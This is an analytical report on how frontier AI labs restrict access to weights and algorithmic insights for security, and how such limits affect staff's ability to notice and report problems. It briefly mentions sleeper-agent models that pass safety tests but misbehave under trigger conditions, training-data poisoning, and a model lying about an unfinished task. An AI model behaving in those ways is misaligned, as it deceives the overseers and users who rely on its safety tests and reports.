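# Small Cleared Teams and Internal Oversight at Frontier AI Labs

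## What frontier labs protect and who inside can see it

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The labs hold secrets that rivals and foreign governments want, and the employees who work with those secrets are also the people best placed to notice when a lab does something dangerous or improper. Security proposals usually include giving fewer people access to the secrets. Critics reply that this also leaves fewer people who could raise an alarm. Who is right depends a good deal on which secrets and which people are involved.

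### The assets

The most obvious thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, estimate that a frontier training run costs close to $1 billion, and note that it requires hardware that export controls aim to keep from America's adversaries. A thief avoids the training cost and doesn't need the hardware for training, although running a stolen model for many users still takes a lot of chips. A saboteur must be able to alter the model or its training data. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2024 demonstration of "sleeper agent" models, which pass safety tests and misbehave only under specific conditions, and a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output with as few as 100 poisoned training examples. Theft leaves the lab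 with a working model, but if sabotage goes undetected, the lab runs and sells the damaged one.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. A person can memorize them, so they can be stolen without copying a file. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications and stole information about how its researchers design models. A saboteur could falsify an experiment and mislead colleagues for months.

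The value of these insights is unclear. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a blog post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders doubt that the labs have much "secret sauce", since models with openly published weights are not far behind closed ones. But they list exceptions. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a model's best size to the amount of training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI also kept o1, an early model trained to reason step by step, secret for about ten months. Buck and Anders care mainly about what would help someone make AI safer, and a competitor might well value the same knowledge more.

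Unreleased models also consist of weights, but they merit separate treatment. A new model typically spends months in internal use before its public release, though the gap varies. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before release, whereas Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model one month after starting to use it internally. Delaney and Acharya argue that a country that steals released models remains a fast follower, while one that steals internal models catches up with the leader. Sabotage is also worse at this stage because labs increasingly use internal models to write code and produce training data for the next generation, so a hidden flaw in one model could pass to its successors.

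The last asset, the lab's own records of tests and decisions, gets less attention in writing on security. These records include evaluation results, incident logs, and notes on why managers went ahead with a release. A thief could learn from them where a model's safeguards fail. Altering or deleting them would mislead everyone who relies on them later, including California, which requires labs under SB 53 to report every three months on risks from internally deployed models.

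For oversight, these records may matter more than anything else on the list. Buck and Anders rank the things employees know and outsiders don't by importance. They put alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend) first, including the problems that come up in it and how the company deals with them, and algorithms last. Spies and overseers therefore want only some of the same information. Weights are extremely valuable to a thief, but inspecting them reveals almost nothing about whether the lab is behaving well. A regulator would learn much more from a failed safety test, which is worth far less to a thief than the weights are.

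### Insiders as a risk and as a check

Insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access causes harm, on purpose or by mistake. The 2023 hacker was not an insider because nobody had given that person access. An insider need not work for the lab. In July 2025, a staffer at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Deliberate harm could come from an employee who sells weights, gives in to blackmail, or poisons training data out of a grudge.

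Internal oversight happens when people who work at a lab notice, question and report its conduct. It includes whistleblowing to a regulator, but much more often it means an engineer asking in a meeting why the team dropped a test, or a researcher refusing to sign off on a result. Outsiders never hear about most of this, but it may still change what the lab does.

Insider leaks and internal oversight both depend on access. An employee who can read the results of a dangerous-capability test can send them to a foreign intelligence service or to the board's safety committee. This is why people argue about how many employees should have access.

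### Four different numbers

People on both sides of the argument tend to talk about "how many people" a lab has or lets in, but the phrase could refer to at least four different numbers.

| Number | Who it covers | What a cut would change |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | Everyone the lab employs, including sales and recruiting | Very little by itself |
| People with custody | Those who can copy, move or alter a protected asset | How many could steal or sabotage it directly |
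| People with visibility | Those who can see what the lab and its models are doing, without being able to copy or alter the asset | How many could notice a problem |
| People free to speak | Those who can take a concern outside the lab without breaking a contract or a law | How many could tell anyone else |

People with custody usually have visibility too, so there are more possible observers than the third row shows. The fourth number matters for oversight only where it includes people with visibility, since a salesperson who has no confidentiality agreement but can't see the research has nothing to report.

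A policy of "reducing access" to an unreleased model could mean withdrawing permission to copy its weights or withdrawing permission to query it. An engineer who can query the model through an internal interface but cannot read the files that hold its weights has visibility without custody. If she once had permission to copy the weights and the lab withdrew it, the lab would have one fewer potential thief, and she could still notice the model lying about a task it had not finished or helping with a request it should refuse. If the lab closed the interface to her instead, it would lose an observer without reducing the number of people able to copy the weights.

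Visibility and custody are not entirely separate, though. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train another model, a technique called distillation. Buck and Anders think the makers of open-weight models have probably relied on it substantially. An engineer with unlimited and unlogged queries can therefore copy some of the model's ability without access to the weights, so a lab that wants to give her only visibility has to limit and log her queries. If she can also change the model's training code, she has custody as far as sabotage is concerned, whatever the permissions on the weight files.

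Through the interface, she can see how the model behaves, but not the training data, other teams' test results, or the meeting where managers decided that a failed test was good enough. She could therefore miss misbehavior by an executive even if she caught the model misbehaving.

A lab can often let people see a model's behaviour while keeping the weights out of reach. It can't protect algorithmic insights this way, because a researcher who understands a new training method can take it to a competitor, and no file permission will prevent that. The lab therefore has to choose how many people should know about such methods.

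Buck and Anders say that the labs have some internal compartments (bodies of information open only to a named list of people), but guess that a technical employee still has more than half of the information advantage that the chief executive has over a well-connected outside researcher. They estimate that, for someone trying to make AI go well, working inside a lab is as useful as knowing now what outsiders will know in about two and a half months. This is one researcher's guess, though the lab staff he asked gave a similar median. The estimate covers general knowledge about AI, most of which eventually becomes public. It doesn't measure the value of having someone inside who saw evidence of a cover-up, which might never become public. Buck and Anders expect the employee's advantage to grow if one lab pulls clearly ahead, because that lab would be under less pressure to release its models.

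According to the same post, Buck's contacts in AI safety usually tell him only what their employer would approve of, but other researchers sometimes volunteer things that look like leaks of important secrets. Whether people share what they know evidently depends on temperament and loyalty as well as on contracts.

### Are lab staffs shrinking?

Anthropic's staff grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The article draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that precedes a public sale of shares in the United States, which the company filed on 26 October. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) gives "more than 3,500", which looks like an older count. The filing's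 figure is the better one to use because it is dated.

The evidence for the other two labs is much thinner. OpenAI's British arm averaged 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*), but that figure is weak evidence about the company as a whole. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, an unofficial tracker of job adverts, listed 749 open roles across 33 teams on 21 August 2026. This suggests growth, but adverts don't measure headcount, and one for a researcher in robustness and safety training had been open for more than three years. Google DeepMind offers no 2026 headcount to compare with Anthropic's. The claim that frontier labs are growing is therefore well supported for Anthropic, likely true for OpenAI and undocumented for DeepMind.

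Anthropic has grown unevenly. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues studied the company's own workforce data. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, reports that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of all staff as sales, finance and recruiting grew faster. Juniors fell from 21% to 14% of technical staff, and from 27% to 9% of technical hires. Because total staff grew rapidly, both groups still grew in number. Applied to the headcounts above, the shares imply that technical staff rose from about 570 to nearly 3,000, and junior technical staff from about 120 to a little over 400. These estimates are rough because the dates don't line up exactly, but the direction is not in doubt.

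Most of these people are new. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky puts median tenure at Anthropic at roughly nine months. Growth alone makes that plausible. If a company triples steadily over a year, as Anthropic roughly did, and nobody leaves, half its staff will have been there for less than eight months. Many of the people who could in principle notice a change in how the lab tests its models were not there for the previous change.

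### How much of the work AI now does

AI systems do a large part of the labs' work. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya reported that AI wrote over 25% of Google's new code, though that figure is old for this field.

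Wilmers and colleagues also found that by August 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation alone, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The study counts the running time of interactive sessions that an employee directs, excludes any wait longer than 30 minutes, and assumes that employees work 40 hours a week. Agents spent about 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a human, so some of the counted hours may well be idle. But the count seems to exclude agents that run without an employee steering them.

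Hours and lines of code don't measure how much of the research a person or an AI did. A person may spend ten minutes choosing an experiment that determines a month of agent work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track directly how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and where computing power goes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as Anthropic's core business plan.

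All this can reduce the number of people around a project even as the company's total headcount grows. Around a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one product design team used to write short pieces of text for the company's website, but AI took over that work in the spring and the team moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. People stopped doing the old work without anyone having to lose a job. If the same happened to a group that trains models, a team of 40 could become a team of 10 in a company that had tripled in size. No lab publishes headcounts for individual teams, which are the numbers that matter most here, so this remains an inference about what may be happening.

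Employees can also see less of what happens at a lab without losing access to anything. Even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The study describes private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". Discouraging private work partly offsets the loss of visibility by pushing more of the lab's conduct into written records that can be inspected, though people read a smaller fraction of it.

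When a lab cuts the number of people who can take or alter its most valuable assets, does it also cut the number who can notice and report problems? When it does, which protections are worth that loss as AI takes over more of the work?

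## The security argument for fewer people with access

The case for restricting access to a lab's most valuable assets rests on four premises:

1. States want these assets.
2. People are one of the main routes to them.
3. Each additional person with access adds risk.
4. Vetting lowers the risk that each person poses.

If all four premises hold, labs should limit access to a small number of vetted people. Writers on AI security tend to argue for some of these premises and assume the rest, and some are better supported than others.

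### How well the premises hold up

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a lab that is close to automating AI research. A model that could do such research might speed up the development of its own successors, so a rival government would have good reason to steal it or to stop the lab from having it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A country that can't get enough chips could make up some of the shortfall by stealing algorithms.

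Both are arguments about motive, not records of theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked beyond recall. The models came from Meta and Mistral and leaked publicly, with no sign that a foreign intelligence service was involved. But many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, so the lack of a public case of state theft is only weak evidence that states aren't trying.

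There is more agreement that people are a route for stealing a lab's secrets. Intelligence services use the term human intelligence for recruiting, tricking and pressuring people. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked it as the top threat to algorithmic insights, and RAND's interviewees generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk to weights. In the 2025 policy proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also counts people among the most common routes of attack. The methods include bribery, extortion, seduction, and placing a trained agent among a lab's job applicants. Some people give a spy information without ever knowing it, for example by answering friendly technical questions at a conference dinner.

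RAND adds that a recruiter can pose as anyone. The recruiter may claim to support transparency when approaching an employee who thinks the lab should be more open, or claim to want to slow AI down when approaching one who thinks it is advancing too quickly. Employees with these views are probably also the most likely to become whistleblowers, so a security team may struggle to tell a manipulated employee from a conscientious one.

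However, human intelligence is only one of nine categories of attack in RAND's list, which also includes software flaws, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins. Strength against one category doesn't make up for weakness against another, so a lab with ten perfectly loyal employees could still lose its weights to a hacker.

The claim that each person adds risk usually appears as a rule of thumb. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the more employees or contractors work with an insight, the higher the risk of its theft or leakage, but they offer no data. The reasoning is simple probability. Suppose each of n people has the same independent chance p of giving the asset away in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, this is 63% for 1,000 people and 3% for 30. Vetting that made each person ten times safer would cut the 1,000-person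 figure to about 10%, so with these made-up numbers, shrinking the group reduces risk more than improving the vetting.

The benefit of a cut is probably smaller than the formula implies, because the risk from each insider isn't independent of the others. A state that needs only one source can concentrate its effort on the 30, which raises p for each of them. Only the record of insider cases can settle whether actual thefts rise with the number of people who have access.

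Vetting has the weakest support of the four. Thiergart and colleagues base a system of tiers on it but doubt that private companies can do it well enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the use of cleared staff a more direct, though imperfect, defence against planted agents than compartments. Neither group estimates how much safer a vetted person is. The conclusion holds even if vetting is weak, because a lab that can't change p much has more reason to keep n small and to stop anyone from acting alone.

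### Where the proposals come from

The main proposals come from a fairly small circle of people. Nevo is the first author of the 2024 report on weights, a co-author of the 2026 report on insights and the sole author of the 2025 proposal. Thiergart and colleagues take their target, Security Level 5, from the 2024 report. Anthropic's deputy security chief and the former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud advised on both documents. This overlap is expected in a young field with few specialists, but it makes the proposals' agreement weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached it.

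### RAND's five levels for weights

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and only two specialists in insider threats. It then defined five security levels according to the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
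| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; an insider has far less money but already has access |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

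Protection against insiders begins at level 3. A lab at level 2 keeps its weights on servers rather than laptops and logs sensitive uses of them, but it does not claim to stop an employee who tries to steal them. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Level 3 also includes two measures that RAND describes as critical to reducing insider risk. The first is cutting the number of people authorised to access the weights, and the second is hardening the software people use to work with the weights, so that they can use a model but not copy it. Other measures at this level include approval by several people for sensitive interactions, a programme to detect insider threats, and a way for staff to report security risks.

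The interviewees' main disagreements included how far labs should cut the number of people with access to weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure without an aggressive cut, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND doesn't choose a number, but it argues that better interfaces would ease the trade-off, since most work with weights doesn't require anyone to read the whole file. Such interfaces would let labs give fewer people custody of the weights without reducing visibility.

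The higher levels change working life much more. At level 4, labs ban unauthorised devices, occasionally test employees' integrity, and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. They also prioritise preventing leaks over other organisational goals. That priority makes sense for weights, but a lab that applied it to its safety records could use it against a whistleblower. At level 5, people can physically access the weights only under supervision, and protection matches what the US government requires for its most sensitive compartments. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

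The experts agreed less about the higher levels. Opinions on levels 4 and 5 ranged from the view that level 3 would already stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the latter view is right, limiting access to a handful of people wouldn't keep out the state attackers people usually cite to justify the limit, though it would still help against weaker ones.

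### Algorithmic insights, level by level

RAND left algorithms out of its 2024 report partly because they are hard to secure. Many more people need to know a model's architecture than need to handle its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed securing algorithms in July 2026. They kept RAND's five security levels and five classes of attacker, and made compartments the main defence.

They illustrate this by following one request through every level. At an imaginary lab, a team has developed a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, who works on a different team that selects training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix.

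At level 1, the lab has ordinary good security, such as encrypted communications and protected laptops. Any employee who can log in can read any insight, so Chen opens the other team's files and reads the full recipe.

At Level 2, teams share sensitive research on a need-to-know basis, only with colleagues whose work requires it. They rely on managers' judgement rather than formal lists. Chen asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, and the leader sends a summary. A thief who takes over Chen's account now gets her team's files and the summary, but not the recipe.

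Although it is early on the scale, this level also includes protection from reprisal for staff who report security concerns, including abuses by insiders. But the measure addresses threats to the lab's security, and it doesn't obviously protect someone who reports that managers ignored a failed safety test.

At level 3 the compartments become formal. Each has a codeword, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement, which members sign in addition to the general one. Monitoring software learns each employee's normal behaviour and flags departures from it, such as a sudden jump in the number of files someone opens. The lab also screens new hires for sensitive roles and makes random checks of desks and devices. Chen gets a sanitised summary through a logged channel, and the system raises an alert because it has no record of an earlier transfer between those two compartments. Brass-Gershovich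 and colleagues expect staff to notice these constraints, but think they are no stricter than those defence contractors already work under.

Level 4 is aimed at state agencies, and many of its rules follow employees outside work:

- Nobody can open the most sensitive insights alone.
- The lab reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive research.
- Staff need approval for international travel, and those with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion.
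- People in powerful roles must take holidays and rotate duties, so that a stand-in has a chance to spot misuse.
- A security team compares building-entry logs with travel, unusual meetings and the content of employees' communications.

The lab also gives different people slightly different versions of documents, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Chen's request now needs two approvals, and her copy of the summary contains a hidden marker unique to her.

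At level 5, only people cleared within a single national system, such as US persons, may see certain insights, and the lab doesn't routinely share them with foreign staff. Anyone in a top compartment works only in that compartment, and moving to another requires a formal review and perhaps a cooling-off period. Remote work ends, and the lab may require some staff to live on site. Chen no longer knows who works on the recipe. Her question goes through administrators who may know that a request exists but not what it is about. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and she receives it on removable media under a two-person rule.

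Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that working within a single compartment is particularly difficult in AI research, where people often need to combine insights from several areas. The scenario also suggests a problem they don't discuss, which is that people may be unable to check what they are told. At level 1 Chen could check what her colleagues told her against the recipe, but by level 5 she has to trust a summary from people whose names she doesn't know, and she might never find out if it were wrong.

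### How much expert opinion can settle

These levels are based on organised expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 participants, ten in person and ten who contributed separately, and also conducted eight 45-minute interviews. Experts rated, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether the lab could mitigate it. The researchers combined these ratings into five-point scores and compared the attackers' capability with the strength of the defences to see where a level was too weak or too strong.

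Most of the participants worked in security. Four were security engineers, four led security teams and three knew about human intelligence attacks, with some people in more than one category. Only one had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety. Such a panel is better able to judge how a spy would approach a researcher than how a codeword system would affect a research group or its willingness to raise concerns.

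The participants agreed strongly that labs need compartments and that insiders are a primary risk. They also generally accepted that strong security is necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justify the costs at a particular organisation. Participants from the intelligence world mostly thought physical measures such as soundproofed rooms were essential to defend against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

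The disputed drawbacks were lost productivity, weaker collaboration and harm to culture, much as they had been among RAND's interviewees two years earlier. Neither list includes weaker internal oversight. The researchers set out to ask about attacks and defences, so the omission doesn't show that the experts would have dismissed the concern. But it does mean that their support for compartments is not a judgement that the benefits outweigh the oversight that may be lost.

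Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a lab would need to protect a given insight from a given attacker, but leave it to the lab to decide which insights deserve protection. They do not call for level 5 throughout a lab. A lab could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

### The SL5 Standard's five tiers

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants frontier labs to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, applies vetted access to every job in a lab. Each position gets one of five sensitivity levels based on its access to protected models and critical systems, from tier 1 for ordinary corporate access to tier 5 for the custodians of the weights.

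| Tier | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Baseline checks at tier 1; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| 3 | Closer monitoring and more frequent rescreening | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Notice of travel; acceptance of dual authorisation |
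| 5 | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of work in compartmented systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the lab |

People at every tier fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. The lab checks it against the sources a private company can lawfully consult. It rescreens people at tier 1 every 18 months and people at tier 5 every 13 months.

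The two-person rule requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on protected models. For any operation on the weights, at least one of them must be a tier 5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues also apply the rule to hardened areas called Red Zones, where two authorised people must be present at all times. People at tier 5 may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including tier 4 staff, needs a tier 5 escort throughout, and the lab logs what they do.

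The draft's access rules could make the top tier much bigger than the word "custodian" suggests. The draft separates the enclaves that hold the weights from a wider network where researchers run experiments, which should let most researchers work without custody of the weights. But it also places every access point to the wider network inside a Red Zone. Read literally, this rule requires a researcher who wants to use that network to hold the highest clearance or work all day beside someone who does. The lab would have to give the top clearance to a large number of researchers or spend a great many hours escorting them. The draft is version 0.1, so later versions may well change this.

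Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearance, but they leave open whether private vetting can be enough against the most capable states. Labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. This doubt is also part of their case for the two-person rule. If vetting can't reliably identify a recruited employee, requiring a second person at least prevents that employee from acting alone.

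### Nevo's and Aschenbrenner's proposals

In a 2025 proposal, Nevo argues that the government should be involved from the start because labs left to themselves will spend too little on security. They bear only part of the harm from a compromised model, and a lab that spends heavily on its own loses ground to competitors. Nevo therefore wants federal security agencies to develop screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, and accepts that this may need exceptions to employment law. The rules for the US nuclear industry provide a precedent.

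The same proposal envisages government-owned data centres, costing tens of billions of dollars, that only vetted people needed to run them could enter. All interfaces to the weights, including those for insiders, would resist both copying and changes made by one person alone. Nevo presents this as a way to create options, with the government and the labs developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them all. Some of the slowdown in research and loss of oversight would therefore occur only if someone chose to switch the system on.

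Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more drastic case in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that labs did not protect their model weights or algorithmic secrets well enough to stop a determined state from stealing them, and that protecting the secrets was more urgent. He estimated that perhaps only dozens of people need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, so a lab could vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely. For later and more powerful systems, he wanted researchers to work in secure government-style facilities, with clearances and constant monitoring.

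His "dozens" was an estimate of how many people need to understand one breakthrough. A lab with 20 breakthroughs might have several hundred such people, most of whom would know about only one breakthrough. Some of RAND's interviewees wanted a similar number, the "low tens", but as a limit on how many people across a whole company have custody of the weights.

### A limit on access, not on payroll

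These proposals concern access, and none calls for a lab to employ fewer people. RAND wants fewer people authorised to access the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want fewer people to know all of a lab's most sensitive techniques. Thiergart and colleagues assign tiers to the entire workforce, including people who never work with a model, and Nevo limits who can enter a data centre.

Security of this kind limits how small the trusted group can be, as well as how large, because several of the measures would need more staff. Compulsory holidays require trained stand-ins, and visitors to a Red Zone need escorts. A lab that kept two custodians in one such area around the clock would use 336 person-hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs, not counting cover for leave. With several sites, the two-person rule alone could raise the number of custodians to the low tens.

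A lab that lays off staff because AI can do their work therefore can't cite these proposals as its reason. Having fewer staff may make security easier, but the lab could have satisfied the proposals by keeping those people and removing their permission to copy the weights.

The proposals differ in what they take away from the people who stay. Those for weights mostly take away custody. With insights, a lab can't separate custody from visibility, so the compartments in the 2026 report reduce what people know. The agreements, publication reviews and monitoring that come with the compartments may also reduce how freely people speak.

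### What the labs have committed to

In 2025, Nevo compared two labs' public commitments with this scale and found them weak. Google DeepMind planned to reach only level 2, which doesn't cover insiders, for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

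When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, alongside the release of Claude Opus 4, it described controls that included two-person authorisation for access to model weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. But its policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope, and defined them to include anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore left out the employees of greatest concern in the security argument, although some of the controls would have made theft harder for them too.

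All three positions date from 2025, and the labs may have changed their rules since. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already have the level 1 and 2 measures for algorithmic insights. That fits Buck and Anders's guess about how much ordinary technical employees know, since employees would presumably know much less if the labs had formal compartments. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work of Thiergart and colleagues, who note that the people thanked in the draft don't necessarily endorse it. The labs are evidently interested in what level 5 would require, but their staff's contributions don't commit them to adopting the standard.

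## Whether the number of people with access predicts theft and sabotage

Only one of the four premises behind the security proposals, that each additional person adds risk, gives labs a reason to cut the number of people with access. The arithmetic behind this premise makes short access lists look very attractive. But the record of insider cases only partly supports it, mainly because some people are much riskier than others and because spies choose whom to approach.

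### The arithmetic

If each of n people with access independently has a yearly chance p of stealing, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that nobody steals. With an illustrative p of 0.1%, the chance of a theft is 63% for 1,000 people and 5% for 50.

The curve is very flat for long lists. Cutting a list from 5,000 people to 3,000 lowers the chance of at least one theft a year only from 99% to 95%, although the expected number of thefts, n times p, falls from five a year to three. Which figure matters depends on the asset. A lab loses control of a model's weights the first time someone copies them, so a moderate cut to a very long list does little to protect them. The same cut does more to protect algorithmic insights, because the lab loses those a few at a time and fewer thefts mean fewer losses.

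Risk grows with years of access just as it does with the number of people. Fifty people with access for ten years present the same 39% risk as 500 people with access for one year. Someone who learns a training method still knows it after leaving, so for insights, n should include former members of the list for as long as the method stays valuable. If the people on a 50-place list are replaced every year or two, n can grow far beyond 50.

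### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that everyone has the same p. When risks differ, the result depends on the sum of the individual probabilities, and headcount alone predicts it poorly. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people each have a 2% chance of stealing in a year and the other 950 would never do it. The average is still 0.1%, and the chance of a theft is about 64%. If the lab keeps access for only 50 people, chosen at random, the chance falls to about 5%. But if those 50 happen to be the risky ones, the chance is still 64%, even though 950 people have lost access.

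A lab that shortened its access list would keep the researchers who know most and the engineers who run the systems that hold the weights. A spy service would probably pick the same people. Removing an accountant from the list for a training recipe shortens it by one, but the accountant probably never opened the file and couldn't have explained it to a buyer. To keep the safer researchers instead, a lab would need screening that can identify them.

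A cut could also raise p for the people who remain. A spy service can concentrate on them, and if 50 people have to do work that many more used to share, some will be tired and resentful. They will also have fewer colleagues who might notice someone copying files at odd hours. The table shows how large these effects would have to be to offset the benefit of the cut.

| People with access | Yearly chance for each person | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
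|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 63% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 still helps unless p rises about twentyfold, which overwork alone seems very unlikely to cause. Cutting it from 1,000 to 500 gains nothing if p doubles. The objections are therefore weak against very deep cuts and much stronger against the moderate cuts that a growing company is more likely to make.

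Deliberate recruitment may not fit the formula. Suppose a spy service has the time and money to approach 20 people, each of whom has a 2% chance of agreeing. Its chance of success is 33% whether the list holds 1,000 names or 50, because it can approach only 20 of them either way. Shortening the list lowers that chance only when fewer than 20 names remain. Limiting access to "dozens" of people may therefore not reduce the risk from a state that recruits, though a short list might make it harder to find out who is on it. The formula fits thefts by volunteers better, because each additional person with access is another potential volunteer. It probably fits accidents best, because nobody selects the careless employee in advance.

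The remaining assumption is that people and AI agents act independently. Insiders sometimes recruit one another, and AI agents running on the same model could all fail in the same way. If 1,000 people consisted of 500 pairs who always acted together, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 63% to 39%. However, each theft would then involve two insiders, who could defeat a rule requiring two people to approve an action.

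### What the records of American spies show

The best public data on who becomes a spy come from the US defence department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) used the center's database to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. The database covers people convicted in court and some who defected, died or made plea bargains when there was clear evidence against them. Researchers coded each case mostly from open sources such as press reports and books. Herbig compared 68 people who began before 1980, 74 who began in the 1980s and 67 who began between 1990 and 2015.

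The database contains offenders but not the far larger number of people who had the same access and stayed loyal, so it gives no rate of spying per person. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division keeps a database of insider fraud, theft and computer sabotage, which has the same limitation because it also collects incidents. Data from nuclear facilities don't provide a rate either. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) lists the scarcity of data among the main difficulties in detecting insiders there.

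None of this evidence directly measures whether theft or sabotage rises with the number of people who have access. A proper test would need data on how many people could reach each asset, for how long, and how many thefts followed, including those discovered years later. It would also have to adjust for the value of each secret, because organisations restrict their most valuable secrets most tightly and spies want those most. Otherwise, short access lists could appear to increase theft even if they reduced it.

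The figures allow a rough check on the illustrative p of 0.1%. Of the 67 people who began offending since 1990, 37 held a security clearance, which is about 1.4 new cleared offenders a year. The US had a little over 4 million clearance holders in 2015. If that number is typical of the period, the known rate was about one in 3 million per person per year, about 3,000 times lower than p. Even if only one case in a hundred became public, a list of 1,000 people would have a yearly risk of about 3%.

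This is probably too low for a frontier lab, because most clearance holders never handle anything that a foreign state would spend years trying to get, while the people with custody of a leading model's weights do. The clearance holders had also passed government checks. Still, anyone who argues that each lab employee has a one in a thousand chance of stealing the weights every year is assuming that lab employees are enormously riskier than the average clearance holder.

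Herbig's findings are more useful for testing the assumptions. In the most recent group, 39 people volunteered and 27 were recruited. The volunteers fit the formula. Of the 27 recruits, 16 were approached by a foreign intelligence service and 11 were brought in by friends or relatives. Marta Velazquez, who spied for Cuba, befriended Ana Montes at graduate school in 1984 and recruited her. Montes spied for 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, so a shorter list of people with access to intelligence on Cuba would surely still have included her.

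The share of offenders with no clearance when they began rose from 18% before 1980 to 28% in the 1980s and 43% after 1990. Part of this rise occurred because prosecutors charged, and Herbig counted, a wider range of offences. But the rise also shows how much information people can get without being on an official list. Herbig identified how all 62 people without a clearance got, or claimed to have got, their information.

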